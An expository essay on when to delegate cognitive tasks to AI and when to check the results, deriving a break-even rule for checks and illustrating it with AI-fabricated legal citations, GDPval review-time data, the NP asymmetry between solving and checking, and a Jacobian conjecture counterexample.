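# Which cognitive tasks to hand over to AI, and how far to let AI check the results

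## The decision: who does the task and who checks it

A cognitive task is a piece of work whose product is information, such as a diagnosis, a translation, a proof or a legal memo. AI systems can now do many of these tasks, so a person or organisation has to decide who does each one and who, if anyone, checks the result before somebody relies on it. Psychologists and engineers have written about dividing work between people and machines since the 1950s, under the name "function allocation". Checking matters more now than it did then, because an AI can produce in minutes a result that takes a person hours to verify.

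A lawyer writing a brief might want a list of precedents, meaning earlier court decisions that support the client's position. The lawyer can get this list in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who makes the list | Who checks it before filing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself | The lawyer | The lawyer, in the course of the work |
| Checked delegation, with a person as checker | An AI | The lawyer or a colleague, who looks up and reads each case |
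| Checked delegation, with an AI as checker | An AI | A second AI model or a citation-checking program |
| Handing over entirely | An AI | Nobody |

Lawyers have made the news by handing work over to AI entirely. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, and may cite court cases that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material by the Paris-based law lecturer Damien Charlotin, records ten fabricated cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Charlotin has also built an automated reference checker, so a machine can do the checking too. The same checker would work on a brief that a person wrote without AI, which is one reason to decide separately who does a task and who checks it.

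The answers can differ even within one list of cases. A program can confirm that every case exists while the lawyer reads the three that the argument depends on. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) likewise say that whoever performs a research activity may differ from whoever has the authority to accept its result. They add that a person's approval counts only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation. A Delaware case covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* is a fair illustration. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, was nominally another reader of the brief, but received it at the last minute with hardly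 any time to read it, and took responsibility for it anyway.

### The quantities behind the choice

The *error rate*, e, is the probability that the AI's result is wrong, and it depends on what counts as wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted refusals, unresponsive answers and claims without citations as incomplete. The hallucination rates ran from 17% to 33%, according to the summary in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate and was accurate 42% of the time. Its e was therefore about 33% for a lawyer who only feared false statements, but 58% for one who needed a usable answer. These figures are for old tools, but e still depends on which results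 the user counts as wrong.

The error rate also depends on what counts as one result. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a list of twenty has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.98²⁰). For a court filing, the 33% figure is the relevant one, because a judge will object to one fake case even if the other nineteen are real.

The *detection rate*, q, is the probability that a checker notices an error. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the checker rejects a correct result, as when the lawyer strikes out a good precedent after misreading it. Suppose an AI supplies 100 citations, of which 5% are wrong (e = 5%), and a colleague checks them with q = 90% and f = 2%. On average, the colleague catches 4.5 of the five bad citations, misses 0.5, and rejects 1.9 of the 95 good ones. The probability that a result is wrong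 and gets through is e(1 − q), and the probability that it is correct and gets rejected is (1 − e)f.

The *cost of a check*, c, is the time or money that one check takes, and the *redo cost*, H, is what it costs a person to do the task from scratch. At ten minutes a citation, checking those 100 citations takes nearly 17 hours. If the research would have taken the lawyer 30 hours unaided, the check alone uses up more than half of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The *loss*, L, is the harm that follows when somebody uses a wrong result. Mistakes that look the same can lead to very different losses. The sanctions in Delaware were $3,000, but Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case over false AI citations and then ordered the responsible lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.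 A fake citation in a private note that the lawyer never uses does almost no harm. Whether a check is worth making depends on how c compares with the loss that the check can be expected to prevent.

One checker can have very different detection rates for different errors. Looking up a case in a database almost always exposes an invented one, but finding that a real case does not support the argument requires reading it. A missing precedent is even harder to detect, since the surest way to find one is to repeat the search, at a cost close to H. A recent US state court rule, which UNC Law Library quotes, requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A list of real, accurately cited but irrelevant cases would satisfy this rule. The rule is a *specification*, a statement of what a correct result must satisfy, and a check cannot catch errors that its specification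 allows.

Professional guidance already relies on these quantities, though it doesn't use the symbols. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised, in a passage reproduced in Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, that the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". It added that a tool designed specifically for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has experience with it. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong, and test results support the objection on at least one point. The legal-specific tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated in a sixth to a third of cases, so knowing that a tool was designed for lawyers is a poor substitute for knowing its e on the task in hand.

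It would help if the AI could flag the citations most likely to be wrong. Many systems can attach a probability to an answer, and these probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten of the citations given 90% are good. If a system gives 95% to a set of citations and only 80% of them are good, it is overconfident, and a lawyer who trusts the stated figure will check too little. Even calibrated probabilities can be uninformative. If 80% of all citations are good and the AI gives every one 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer can't use its figures to decide which citations to check.

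### Verdicts and finds

The lawyer has two kinds of task, and the same numbers have different consequences for each. "Is this 1987 ruling still good law?" is a *decision task*. Every case must get one verdict, so every error has a consequence. A false yes puts an overruled case in the brief, and a false no discards a useful one. These mistakes usually do different amounts of harm, as a missed cancer and a needless biopsy do in medicine.

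"Find a ruling that supports this unusual argument" is a *discovery task*. There are many candidates, few of them are right, and one good find may be enough. Searching for a proof or a software flaw is also a discovery task. A wrong candidate does little harm if a checker rejects it, since it wastes only the effort of one check. An AI that is right once in a hundred attempts would be far too unreliable to give verdicts, but it might be excellent at finding proofs, provided that checking a proof is reliable and takes little effort. False alarms are more serious in discovery tasks, because a checker who wrongly rejects the only good candidate makes the search fail.

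### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The oldest well-known answer to who should do what comes from air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors drew up eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts at the right time, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly, deductive reasoning including computation, and doing many things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the statements in full. Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side does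 it better.

Critics point out that the list ignores cost, training and how the work changes over time, and that it has no place for tasks that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. Some, such as the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, reject the whole exercise because, they argue, people and computers have no fixed strengths, and automating one part of a job creates new human weaknesses elsewhere. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main pattern, that people automate a function when the machine does it better. That seems right as far as it goes, but which tasks machines do better has changed. In 1951 the list firmly assigned finding precedents, or recalling relevant facts from a very large store, to people, and it no longer belongs there. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes and warned that they could not foresee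 what machines would be able to do. Their list also has no entry for people and machines checking each other's work.

Half a century later, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the two columns with a separate scale for each of four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each function. The lawyer might let software do all the searching and most of the summarising, but choose the cases personally and never let a program file the brief. The paper's main criterion for choosing the levels is the effect on the people involved, since automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Its secondary criteria, reliability and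 the severity of the consequences, correspond roughly to e and L.

### What people want to delegate, and what can be verified

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked what people want machines to do, whereas both schemes above start from what machines can do. They listed 100 tasks, from jury duty to house cleaning, and collected about 1,000 survey responses on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust, and then chose among four degrees of delegation: no AI (1), a person leads and the AI assists (2), the AI leads and a person assists or confirms (3), and full automation (4). In the half of the survey that asked about doing the task oneself, respondents also rated motivation.

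The most common answer was 2. None of the 100 tasks had an average score as high as 3.5, which would have indicated a preference for full automation. Scheduling a business meeting averaged 3, diagnosing flu 2.4, diagnosing cancer 2, and explaining a cancer diagnosis to the patient 1.4. Of the factors measured, trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate (0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it). The perceived impact of failure, which is the same as L, showed no significant correlation with willingness to delegate after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

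That last result is a reason not to use the survey as a guide to good delegation. The survey is better evidence of which arrangements people will resist. A sensible rule would give loss a lot of weight, but it was barely related to these respondents' preferences. There were also only about five responses per task, agreement among respondents was low, and the attitudes date from before the current generation of AI. The scale doesn't separate who does a task from who checks it. Option 3 roughly means that AI does the task and a person checks it, and no option covers an AI whose work another AI checks.

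*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegating it, including criticality (how bad failure would be), uncertainty, reversibility and subjectivity. It relies most on verifiability, which is how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome. This is the basis for a rule the paper calls "contract-first decomposition", under which a task is delegated only if its outcome can be precisely verified. A task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify is split further until each piece matches a check that somebody can run, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

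The lawyer's list of cases splits quite well into pieces that can be checked separately. The lawyer can look up whether each case exists, whether the quotation is exact and whether a later court has overruled it. Someone has to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument. There is no obvious way to split the question of whether the list is complete into checkable pieces, so the rule seems to require the lawyer either not to delegate or to accept something weaker than precise verification. The brief as a whole can also be unsound even if each piece is correct.

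Where direct inspection is impractical, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a third-party auditor, a cryptographic proof, or a game in which several agents judge the result and the majority earns the reward. These do not establish the same thing. A cryptographic proof can show that a given program ran correctly on a given input, which is some way short of showing that its legal research is right, and a majority of agents helps little if they all make the same mistake. The authors also exempt short, low-stakes tasks with predictable outcomes, because there the overhead could exceed the value of the task. Their framework is a design proposal. It contains no experiment and no threshold, so it identifies what to measure without settling how much checking is enough. (Their phrase "trust calibration" means matching trust to real ability, which is broader than the calibration of stated probabilities.)

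### Cheap results, costly checks

That gap matters because of what AI systems can do in late 2026. Zheng and colleagues describe current systems that retrieve literature, write and debug code, analyse data, generate hypotheses, design experiments and help draft the report, and some that combine these steps to carry out most of a research project. One of them, AutoResearchClaw, can move from stage to stage by itself, and a person decides only at set checkpoints whether it continues. In legal research, a 2025 study by the benchmarking company Vals AI found that legal and general-purpose models matched or beat lawyers on accuracy, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). For the appropriateness of answers, Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports scores of 70% for the legal AI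 tools, 67% for ChatGPT and 60% for the lawyers. The lawyers still led on four of the ten question types, by nine points on average, mostly where a question depended on context or on several jurisdictions.

As AI makes tasks quicker to do, checking becomes a larger share of the remaining work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) explains that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible results with little extra effort, while somebody has to verify each complex claim separately. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model on this imbalance and predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than wait for the checkers to catch up, letting hidden risks accumulate. Court records offer some support for this prediction. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions on hallucinated content at the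 end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to a count by the legal-technology vendor Vaquill AI. These totals cannot give an error rate, since nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that were fine or the fakes that no one noticed. Most of these cases involve fake citations, and looking up a citation takes minutes, so the effort of checking cannot be the only reason people skip it.

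## When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. If the AI is rarely wrong or its mistakes do little harm, checking can be more trouble than the mistakes would have been. A short calculation with e, q, f, c, H and L shows when to skip the check.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a law firm has an AI answer a routine research question, and the AI's fee is too small to matter. The answer is wrong with probability e, and a wrong answer that nobody checks costs the firm L, so the expected cost without a check is eL. A check costs c whatever the result and has four possible outcomes. Assume for now that a lawyer redoes every rejected answer from scratch and gets it right.

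| The AI's answer | The checker | Probability | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejects it | eq | H |
| Wrong | Accepts it | e(1 − q) | L |
| Right | Rejects it | (1 − e)f | H |
| Right | Accepts it | (1 − e)(1 − f) | 0 |

With a check, the expected cost is c + eqH + e(1 − q)L + (1 − e)fH. Subtracting this from eL gives the saving, and the check is worth making when

e·q·(L − H) − (1 − e)·f·H > c

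The first term is the benefit of catching errors. Each error caught spares the firm L, but someone has to spend H correcting it. The second term is the work wasted redoing good answers.

Say that e = 5%, q = 80%, f = 2%, L = $2,000, H = $100 and c = $30. The first term is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,900 = 76, and the second is 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9. The check therefore gains $74.10 and costs $30, so the firm should make it. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check gains $13.20, and the firm should skip it. Solving for e gives the threshold:

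e = (c + fH) / (q(L − H) + fH) = 32 / 1,522 = 2.1%

The threshold depends much more on L and the share of errors caught than on the false-alarm rate. Doubling L to $4,000 lowers the threshold to 1.0%, and a checker who catches only 40% of errors raises it to 4.2%. A tenfold rise in false alarms, to 20%, raises it only to 3.2%, because a needless redo costs so much less than a wrong answer.

The same subtraction prices a more thorough check. If another $20 of reading would raise q from 80% to 95%, it would save 0.05 × 0.15 × 1,900 = $14.25 per answer, and the firm should stop at the first check. If L were $10,000, the extra reading would save $74 and be well worth it. (All this takes q and c as fixed for a given check, although a human checker can choose how hard to look.)

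The lawyer can also do the task without AI, and lawyers make mistakes too. If 3% of the lawyer's own answers are wrong, each one costs $100 of time plus an expected loss of 0.03 × 2,000 = $60, or $160 altogether. A redo after a rejection carries the same risk, so it also costs $160 rather than $100. This correction nudges the threshold for checking from 2.1% up to about 2.3%. The expected costs of the three options are then:

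| AI's error rate | Hand over entirely | Check the AI's answer | Do it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $38 | $160 |
| 5% | $100 | $59 | $160 |
| 30% | $600 | $191 | $160 |

With these numbers, the firm should hand the question over entirely if e is below 2.3%, check the AI's answer if e is between 2.3% and about 24%, and not use the AI if e is higher. An AI can be much less accurate than the lawyer and still be worth using. Even without a check, the AI is cheaper than the lawyer until e reaches 8%, because the lawyer's time costs more than the AI's extra errors. The lawyer's own 3% error rate is also above the threshold for checking, so a colleague should check the lawyer's answers too, which would cut their cost from $160 to about $149.

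### A check is information

Decision theorists would call the left-hand side of the rule the "value of information", the most that a person should pay to learn something before acting. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With his numbers, learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because it would do far more to improve the company's own bid.

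Howard's approach gives a quick upper limit on what to spend on a check. A perfect check, with q = 100% and f = 0, would be worth e(L − H), or $95 for the law firm at e = 5%. If every available check costs more than that, the firm doesn't need to estimate detection rates.

It also follows that a check is worthless if its result can't change what anyone does. A reader who receives a brief minutes before the filing deadline, like the local counsel in the Delaware case, is in roughly this position. A checker with too many false alarms can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers and the checker rejects 10% of the good ones. In 10,000 answers, the checker rejects eight of the ten bad answers and 999 good ones, so a rejected answer has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. Redoing it would save $16 on average and cost $100. The firm would do better to ignore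 the rejections, so it shouldn't pay for the check.

### Deming's rule, and why it needs a known error rate

Manufacturers faced this choice long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry after the Second World War, said that a factory buying in parts should inspect all of them if the share that are defective is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and none if it is lower. This is the break-even rule with a perfect checker. When q = 100% and f = 0, the rule simplifies to e > c/(L − H). For the law firm, that threshold is 30/1,900, or 1.6%.

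Deming's rule excludes inspecting only a sample. It applies to a stable process, where every part has the same chance of being defective and inspecting one part reveals nothing about the next. If one check gains more than it costs, so does every other check. At e = 5%, each check leaves the firm $44.10 better off, so checking half of 1,000 answers earns $22,050 and checking all of them earns $44,100.

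The argument no longer holds when the firm doesn't know e. Suppose the AI's error rate on this kind of question is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average, 3%, is above the threshold, and checking all 1,000 answers earns an expected $13,660. But the firm could check 200 first. The checker would find about eight errors among them if the rate is 5%, and one or two if it is 1%, so the firm could usually tell which rate it has, then check the rest if it is 5% and stop if it is 1%. This plan would earn about $20,400 if the sample always identified the rate correctly, and somewhat less in practice. Each early check is now worth more than the error it might catch, because it also helps the firm decide whether to check the other answers.

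A more lasting problem is that the error rate can drift as AI developers update their models and users start asking different questions. A firm that stopped checking when e was 1% was right to do so, but if e then rises to 5%, it loses $44 per answer by not checking and has no way of noticing. Checking one answer in twenty would cost it about 84 cents per answer while e stays at 1%. That is cheap compared with the possible loss, but the sample finds errors slowly, on average one every 500 answers when e is 5% and one every 2,500 when e is 1%. The firm can safely drop the sample only if it has good reason to think e will stay below the threshold, and estimating e from past results has its own difficulties.

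### How long professionals take to review AI work

The law firm's numbers are invented. The best source of real ones is probably *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished piece for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human's work with an AI's without being told which was which.

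On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess one. At median US wages, the work costs $361 and the review $86, so c/H is about a quarter. This kind of review takes much longer than looking up a citation, which takes minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out how long the job would take if an expert tried the AI first. The expert has the model produce the work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With M for the model's running time, R for the review time (the c of the break-even rule) and w for the share of tasks on which the grader preferred the AI's work,

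expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Delegation saves time when this is less than H, or when w is greater than (M + R)/H. The models needed only a few minutes, so the threshold is about 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won 12.5% of its comparisons. An expert who used it would have spent 1 + 109 + 0.875 × 404 = 464 minutes per task, an hour longer than without AI, which the paper reports as a 0.87x "speed improvement". GPT-5 won 39%, which reduces the time to 360 minutes, the reported 1.12x. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a much larger headline figure, with the models roughly 100 times faster than experts, but acknowledges that this counts only the time the model runs and leaves out human oversight.

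An expert who dislikes the first attempt might ask for another. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time for an expert who keeps trying is (M + R)/w. This raises the speed-up to 1.39x for GPT-5 but lowers it to 0.46x for GPT-4o, because the expert reviews eight attempts on average to get one good one. The threshold for trying again is the same 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation underestimates the speed-up, since an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next attempt faster. But it is also biased in the other direction, because a task that a model has failed once is more likely than average to be one it can't do.

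The 27% is also an average over very different tasks. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, but the longest takes 100. The models won most often on tasks that take under two hours. For a particular task, a more useful form of the rule is that delegation saves time if the review takes less than w × H. With a model that succeeds 39% of the time, a two-hour task is worth delegating if the expert can review the result in under 47 minutes.

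### The ceiling on savings

Mandatory review limits the savings from even a perfect model. With w = 100% and a negligible M, the expected time is still 109 minutes, so the average speed-up can be at most 404/109, or about 3.7x. The equivalent limit for cost is 361/86, or about 4.2x.

The cap hardly mattered in 2025, because the models failed so often, but it did by 2026. A conference poster for *GDPval* gave the top model roughly 74% wins and ties, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, along with scores for rival models. Patwardhan and colleagues kept the old speed and cost figures in the conference version of their paper, but the new scores are easy to put into the formula.

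| Model | Success rate | Expected minutes per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 241 | 1.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 189 | 2.1x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 | 2.4x |
| A model that always succeeds | 100% | 109 | 3.7x |

The comparison across years is rough because the 2026 scores count ties as successes, whereas the 2025 analysis defines w as wins alone. The last four rows also leave out the model's running time. Counting ties seems reasonable here, since an expert would presumably accept work as good as a colleague's.

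With GPT-5.5, review takes up 109 of the 170 minutes. Halving the review time would save about 55 minutes per task. Even a flawless model would save only 61 minutes if the review time stayed the same. The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI's later releases. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only Elo ratings, which rank models against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 254 points above GPT-5.5's, so by the standard formula it would win about four comparisons in five. Even an improvement that big can't raise the average speed-up above 3.7x while an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every result.

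On harder work, success rates in late 2026 still fall on both sides of the threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. For a three-hour task, a 46% success rate leaves room for 83 minutes of review, and a 25% rate leaves 45 minutes. For coding, 45 minutes may be enough if tests do most of the checking, but may be far too little if somebody has to read all the code.

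Some tests are harder still. In *GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), the best model scored 12% on a benchmark of specialised work in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. If that were a success rate, and if review and redo took as long as in GDPval, delegation would slow an expert down about as much as GPT-4o did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high GDPval score is therefore weak evidence about w on an organisation's own work. GDPval's tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length. Writing full instructions takes time, too. If it took an hour per task, GPT-5.5's speed-up would fall from 2.4x to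 about 1.8x, and the cap from 3.7x to 2.4x.

### What the time formula assumes

Two of the formula's assumptions make delegation look worse than it is. The first is that a failed attempt has no value, so the expert has to start again. But GPT-5's most common faults included missing content and broken formatting, which an expert could often fix in the AI's draft. If fixing a draft took half as long as doing the task, even a model that never succeeded outright would save time, because checking and fixing would take 311 minutes (109 + 202) instead of 404. The 27% threshold applies only when failed drafts can't be fixed. The second assumption is that nobody reviews the human's work. If a supervisor would also spend 109 minutes reviewing that work, the threshold drops to 21% and the cap rises to 4.7x.

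The 109 minutes could be too high or too low as an estimate for a real review. Graders were ranking two or more pieces of work on an unfamiliar task, which probably takes longer than reviewing one piece on a task the reviewer commissioned. But they also had an expert's version for comparison, which a real reviewer usually doesn't, and that may have made grading faster.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats reviewers as infallible, with q = 100% and f = 0. GDPval's own graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time (an AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time). When Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing entries to more experts, 23% of the new ratings favored the AI's work over the human's. Some of this disagreement reflects taste rather than missed errors, so 71% is not an estimate of q. But reviewers who disagree this much are unlikely to accept all the good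 work and reject all the bad.

With imperfect reviewers, the expected time becomes M + R + H(wf + (1 − w)q). Suppose a careless reviewer checks GPT-5.5's work, catching half of the failures and rejecting 10% of the good work. The job takes 174 minutes on average, almost the same as the 170 with an infallible reviewer, but 7.6% of all tasks end with somebody using substandard work. Catching fewer errors reduces the time because the expert has less to redo, so an organisation that measures only hours saved could mistake worse checking for an improvement.

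### Rare, very large losses

The time formula also omits L. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes". They did have experts rate how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covered harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

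A very large loss can dominate the calculation even if it occurs in only 3% of failures. In the law firm's case, the $30 check was a waste of money at an error rate of 1%, because every error cost $2,000. Suppose instead that one error in ten costs $100,000, while the AI and the checker are as accurate as before. The average loss per error rises to $11,800, the check now gains about $92, and the firm should make it.

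Experience is a poor guide to losses this rare. One answer in 1,000 is now disastrous, so a firm that has used 500 unchecked answers has a 61% chance of having seen no disastrous ones. Checking would then look pointless from its records. The expected-value calculation also assumes that the firm can average its losses over many answers. If a $100,000 loss would close the firm, it should give that loss more weight than it has in the calculation.

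GDPval's figures allow a similar estimate. If GPT-5.5's failures are as severe as GPT-5's were, which nobody seems to have tested, then about 3.9% of its results are bad and 0.45% are catastrophic. Suppose that a bad result costs $1,000, that subpar work is good enough to use, and that a reviewer catches everything worse than that. Catching the bad results then saves only $25 per task (0.039 × (1,000 − 361)), while the review costs $86, so the expert should use the work without a review. If catastrophic results are included, the review is worth its cost when each one costs more than about $13,800. At $100,000 each, catching both kinds saves around $476 per task.

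An expert can check for only the most serious errors instead of doing a full review. Suppose that a catastrophic result costs $5,000. A full review would save $46 per task but cost $86. Ten minutes spent looking only for dangerous errors would cost about $8 and, if it caught half of them, save $10.50. This shorter check would miss most work that is bad but not dangerous, but it would raise the maximum speed-up from 3.7x to about 40x.

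## Tasks that are easier to check than to do

GDPval's graders took about a quarter as long to assess a piece of work as its maker took to produce it. For some tasks the fraction is far smaller. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. According to the historian E. T. Bell, finding the factors took Cole "three years of Sundays", which is about 1,250 hours at eight hours a Sunday. Anyone can confirm the answer by long multiplication in perhaps 15 minutes.

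The asymmetry between doing a task and checking it is the ratio c/H, which here is about 1 to 5,000. The ratio means little without a detection rate, q, because any check can be made quicker if it is allowed to miss errors. Multiplying the factors out in full catches every wrong pair. Multiplying only their last digits (1 × 7 = 7, as required) takes a second but has a q of about 75%, because plausible factors of this number end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a quarter of the possible pairs of those endings give a 7.

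Checking a solved Sudoku means looking over 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes a minute or two however long the puzzle took to solve. But the usual way to check the sum of a column of figures is to add it up again, which takes about as long as the first addition, so c/H is about 1.

The ratio of checking time to doing time is also roughly the success rate an AI needs before delegating a task and checking the results saves time. For GDPval, it was 27%. If an AI found the factors of Cole's number only once in 1,000 attempts, checking them all would take 250 hours of multiplying, which is still a fifth of the time the search took.

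### The idea behind NP

Computer scientists study this asymmetry through a class of problems called NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose you have to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, you can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does in an instant. But with three billion users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

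The class P contains the problems that are easy to solve as well as to check. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Most theorists think they differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but their estimates of how much harder can change. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new method is faster than that, but still much too slow to count as easy. After this result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

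NP is a useful idea for somebody deciding what to delegate, but it guarantees an easy check only for a positive answer. If an AI reports that no group of 300 mutual friends exists, nobody knows of a kind of short proof that it could always supply. The lawyer who wants to confirm that a list of precedents is complete has much the same problem. NP also concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it can't be used to predict how many minutes a particular check will take. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing software still handles the cases people care about well.

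### The argument for handing over whatever is cheap to check

The case for delegating such tasks is popular and mostly sound, but it needs more premises than people usually state.

1. A check exists that costs much less than doing the task.
2. The check catches nearly all the errors that would do harm.
3. The check accepts most good results.
4. The AI succeeds often enough that all the attempts and checks together cost less than H.
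5. Somebody runs the check and acts on the result.

If all five premises are true, handing the task to an AI and checking the result is better than doing it by hand. Premise 4 becomes easier to meet as c/H falls, so an unreliable AI can be valuable for factoring and useless for adding up. Premise 5 can fail even when checking is quick, as it did for the lawyers who filed invented cases they could have looked up in minutes. Premise 3 matters most when good results are rare.

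Premise 2 causes the most trouble, because a check can be easy and reliable but test for the wrong thing. A Sudoku grid could pass all 27 row, column and box checks and still be wrong because it changes the numbers printed in the puzzle. The person checking has to remember that the solution must keep those numbers.

By the break-even rule, a task that is hard to check can still be worth handing over entirely if errors are rare or do little harm.

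### Mathematics: a short calculation and a long proof

The Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1939, turned out in July 2026 to have an answer almost as easy to check as Cole's. It concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return several others by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, two different points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that the same is then true of points any distance apart, so that another polynomial map can always undo the first.

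The counterexample, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable, takes x, y and z to

X = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

Z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much harder to find than it is to check. A reader can confirm with a pencil that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The only other step is some longer algebra to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Terence Tao explains why such a map is hard to find in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find a counterexample. Checking was so quick that Ramos, Hulak and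 de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced.

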